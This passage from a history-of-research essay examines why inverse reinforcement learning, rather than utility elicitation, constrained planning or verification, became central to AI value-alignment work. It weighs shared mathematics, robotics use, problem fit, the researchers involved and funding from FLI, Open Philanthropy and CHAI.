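Inverse reinforcement learning had already dropped that assumption and kept the rest of the model, so CIRL only had to add a second player. Staying close to the standard model also helped in peer review. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that some of the paper's motives could not have got through peer review in 2015. But referees could judge a theorem about a two-player Markov decision process without an opinion on existential risk.

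The work on planning and verification had no such advantage. Weld and Etzioni's agent reasons about lists of facts, and Gordon's rovers follow finite-state automata. Researchers would have had to translate either one before using it with reinforcement learning, and would have had little reason to do so unless they already knew it was worth the trouble.

But utility elicitation needed little translation. Boutilier modelled an interview as a POMDP in 2002, and Regan and Boutilier were asking people about the rewards in Markov decision processes by 2009. The early papers also appeared at the same conferences. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit presented their method of learning utilities from behaviour at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2001, a year after Ng and Russell presented theirs there.

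Economists had an even closer match in Rust's method, and Russell had known of his work since at least 1998. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew on economics to compare a misaligned robot to an employee whose employer rewards the wrong thing, and their references include five works on incentives in organisations. But they do not cite Rust, or Sargent's work on firms. Shared mathematics helps to explain why value learning did not take up symbolic planning, but several methods had the right mathematics, and Russell and Abbeel brought only one of them, inverse reinforcement learning, to value learning.

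### Ten years of robots

Alignment researchers could more easily take up a method that other people still used. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian, who wrote a popular book about the field, traces the method from Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator to a real helicopter at Stanford. By the late 2000s, the helicopter could learn stunts from a human pilot's attempts. According to Christian, even when the pilot could not quite complete a trick, the program inferred what he was attempting and flew it better than he could. This goes beyond the 2004 guarantee, which was only that the apprentice would perform about as well as the expert.

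Roboticists had reason to want something better than copying. As Christian explains, a program that copies a driver will eventually make a small mistake, which puts the car at an angle no human driver would have chosen. The program has no examples of anyone recovering from that position, so it makes a bigger mistake. If it has a 1 percent chance of a slip at each step, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without one. A program with the driver's goal can plan its way back to the road.

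Roboticists could also have solved this problem without inferring the goal. In a method called dataset aggregation, the person and the program take turns driving, so the program gets examples of a person recovering from its mistakes. Another solution was to mount extra cameras pointing left and right and label their pictures with instructions to steer back. Many roboticists still found inverse reinforcement learning useful enough to keep developing.

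In the CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the founding papers of inverse reinforcement learning and research published between 2006 and 2012 that extended or built on it. They could therefore choose among algorithms that handled noisy experts, and they ran one in their own experiment. With only the papers of 2000 and 2004, they would have had to assume a perfect expert or invent an alternative.

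The method also spread beyond Berkeley through robotics. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot called Gemini in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas. After watching someone put a fork to the left of a plate, the robot cannot tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that spot on the table, but it can after a few more demonstrations. Niekum's group also gave robots demonstrations ranked from worse to better. By looking for what changes as the demonstrations improve, a robot can infer a goal that none of the demonstrators fully achieved.

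Elicitation crossed over less, although Boutilier and others applied it to recommender systems and decision support throughout the same decade. Gordon's ideas also stayed in use, in aircraft control. Continuous use therefore cannot explain the difference, and who was using a method probably mattered more. Hadfield-Menell came to alignment from robotics, where people already talked about learning rewards from demonstrations. A student who had been working on travel websites might have used Boutilier's methods instead.

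### How well did the method fit the problem?

Dewey, Bostrom and Soares had asked how a machine could learn what people value, and inverse reinforcement learning looks like a direct answer. In an article by the Future of Life Institute, Russell argues that since nobody seems to know how to program the right objective, a robot should learn it by watching people and interacting with them. That view leaves little use for a planner like Weld and Etzioni's, which needs a user to write down what it must not disturb. This probably explains why Russell and colleagues quoted Weld and Etzioni's warning about unsafe agents but didn't mention their algorithm.

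Utility elicitation fits the question at least as well as inverse reinforcement learning, because its whole purpose was to find out what a person wants. It also learns a person's goals from what they say, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell, who co-invented CIRL, calls inverse reinforcement learning a type of imitation learning, and says he does not expect imitation to be an effective solution for more advanced systems. He expects people to communicate their goals instead. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning cannot take a spoken request as a description of a goal. It can only learn how the person would like it to talk. From the start, Chajewska's program for prenatal testing treated a patient's answers as evidence of what she wanted.

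Watching people may still have one advantage over asking them, because people can't always say what they want. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that anyone asked what a driverless car should do will say "collision avoidance". A car designed only to avoid collisions drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. A person's own driving shows how much risk she accepts for a faster or smoother ride, even if she has never thought about it.

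A good interviewer could also find out that passengers value comfort, but only if somebody had listed comfort among the outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar limit. None of Abbeel and Ng's highway features measured comfort, so their algorithm could not have learned to avoid making passengers sick. In slides for a talk, Russell calls human behaviour the best source of information about human values, but answering a question is also behaviour, so this principle does not favour watching people over asking them.

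A good fit also does not ensure that anyone will notice it. Russell took sixteen years to connect inverse reinforcement learning with safety, and did so in conversation with a philosopher who worked on safety. Amodei and colleagues had no such conversation to prompt them. They cited Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper but did not use its methods when they wrote about side effects.

### Who paid for it

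Before 2015 there was little money for research on AI safety. That year the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, started a grants programme with donations from Elon Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Three of the projects were to develop ways for machines to learn what people prefer by observing them, including one at Berkeley and one at Oxford.

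However, the same programme also funded work that resembled each of the lines of research that alignment researchers left behind. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Daniel Weld*, reports a recommended grant of $200,000 to Weld, who co-wrote *The First Law of Robotics* in 1994. Weld argued in his proposal that planning algorithms can't distinguish good side effects from bad ones, and he offered to develop constraints that an agent would never knowingly violate, which was much the same aim as in the 1994 paper. Alex Aiken proposed to build AI software together with formal proofs that it was correct. Thomas Dietterich wanted systems that would first ensure they avoided unsafe outcomes and only then maximise utility, an order of priorities similar to Geibel and Wysotzki's.

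Russell received about $340,000 from the institute, which was more than Weld received, but not by enough to explain the difference in what followed. Weld had co-written the best-known paper on hand-written constraints, but in Kumar's profile, which dates from about a year after most of the projects began, he talks mainly about getting machine learning systems to explain themselves. He also suggests that a system should ask a person before it carries out an unusual plan, and that it could learn what is usual by watching people.

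The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley was a much larger commitment to Russell's approach. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, with Russell as its leader and Abbeel and Dragan among the co-investigators and collaborators. The first research topic listed was value alignment, with inverse reinforcement learning from sources such as text and video as an example. CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) dates the launch to 29 August. In 2021 the grant was renewed with nearly $12 million over another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

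CHAI cannot have been the original cause, because Hadfield-Menell had been working on value alignment since about 2015. Open Philanthropy backed inverse reinforcement learning largely because it was backing Russell, so its money is hard to treat as a separate explanation. It wanted to help build AI safety as an academic field, and it thought Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of.

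He also had money from funders outside AI safety. Open Philanthropy lists about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. The CIRL paper's acknowledgements list DARPA and Berkeley Deep Drive, a research programme on self-driving cars, alongside CHAI and the Future of Life Institute. Researchers working on a method with uses in robotics could draw on ordinary research budgets as well as the new safety budgets.

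CHAI's list of collaborators also includes Satinder Singh, under his full name, Satinder Singh Baveja. He co-wrote both the paper on repeated inverse reinforcement learning and the one that applied minimax regret to side effects. In this small area of alignment research, elicitation did cross over directly, through someone who knew its methods and was already working on safety. This is some of the best evidence that whether a method crossed over depended on the people involved.

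### Comparing the strands

The table compares each line of research with the five explanations. It includes the economists' work on inferring preferences, the line most similar to inverse reinforcement learning.

| Strand | Did a pioneer work on AI safety in the 2010s? | Markov decision processes? | In use after 2004? | About learning what people want? | Early safety funding? | Uptake in alignment research |
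|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning | Yes, Russell and Abbeel | Yes | Yes, in robotics | Yes | Yes | Direct |
| Utility elicitation | No | From 2002 | Yes, in decision support | Yes | Through Singh | Mostly indirect |
| Economists' inference of preferences | No | Yes | Yes, in economics | Yes | Through Evans | Mostly indirect |
| Planning with constraints | Weld, on a new topic | No | Some | No | Yes | Mostly citations |
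| Verification of learning agents | No | No | Yes, in aircraft control | No | For similar work | Mostly citations |
| Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes | No | For similar work | As a general approach |

Inverse reinforcement learning differs from planning and verification in its mathematics and its fit with value learning, but neither distinguishes it from utility elicitation or the economists' work. The clearest difference from those two is that some of its pioneers turned to safety, and CHAI's funding followed them. Whether a method stayed in continuous use does very little to distinguish inverse reinforcement learning from its neighbours.

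The most plausible account combines these. A method needed suitable mathematics and relevance to the problem before alignment researchers could use it easily. Several methods had both, and Russell's change of interests then determined which got the most attention. If Daphne Koller or Craig Boutilier had started working on the control of advanced AI in 2014, the standard model of value alignment might have been a system that asks people questions about their preferences.

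### Doubts about the comparison

Six cases are very few for testing five explanations. Even if each factor were simply present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and the table covers at most six. We would learn more from a case in which a pioneer pushed hard for a method with unfamiliar mathematics. Weld comes closest, but he moved on to research on explanation, so we can't tell whether his planner failed to cross over because of its mathematics or only because it had no champion.

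The factors also affected one another. Russell's interest brought in money, which paid for students, who kept the method in use. A table with a column for each factor makes them look more independent than they were.

Another problem is that hindsight can make the history look more direct than it was. Christian calls the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences "a key link" between the helicopter work and modern alignment research, but that paper took its basic approach from preference-based reinforcement learning. The two lines of work have a similar aim, which may be all that Christian meant. He mentions in the interview that he is an affiliate of CHAI, and much of the rest of the story comes from Russell and his student, so people at Stanford, Toronto or Oxford might tell it differently.

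The most important objection is that CIRL may not be a case of one field absorbing another's work. Russell and Abbeel had helped invent inverse reinforcement learning and then used it again. Many academics return to their own earlier methods, and if that is what happened here, CIRL would be better evidence about their two careers than about alignment research.

One way to test this is to leave out Russell, Abbeel and their students and see who remains. Soares, Christiano, and Leike and colleagues all discussed the early papers. Owain Evans's project, one of those the Future of Life Institute chose in 2015, aimed to infer people's preferences from their choices without assuming that they choose well. He observed in his proposal that people often plan a route less well than Google Maps does.

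So the idea spread beyond its inventors, but these researchers mostly wrote about what was wrong with it. They did not build on the theorems of inverse reinforcement learning as the CIRL paper had, but they took it seriously as a starting point, which they did not do with Weld and Etzioni's planner.

Without Russell, alignment researchers would probably still have tried to learn values from behaviour, though they might have called it something else and traced it back to Rust. Evans's work suggests this, because he drew partly on economics and used statistical methods that do not depend on the algorithms of 2000 or 2004.
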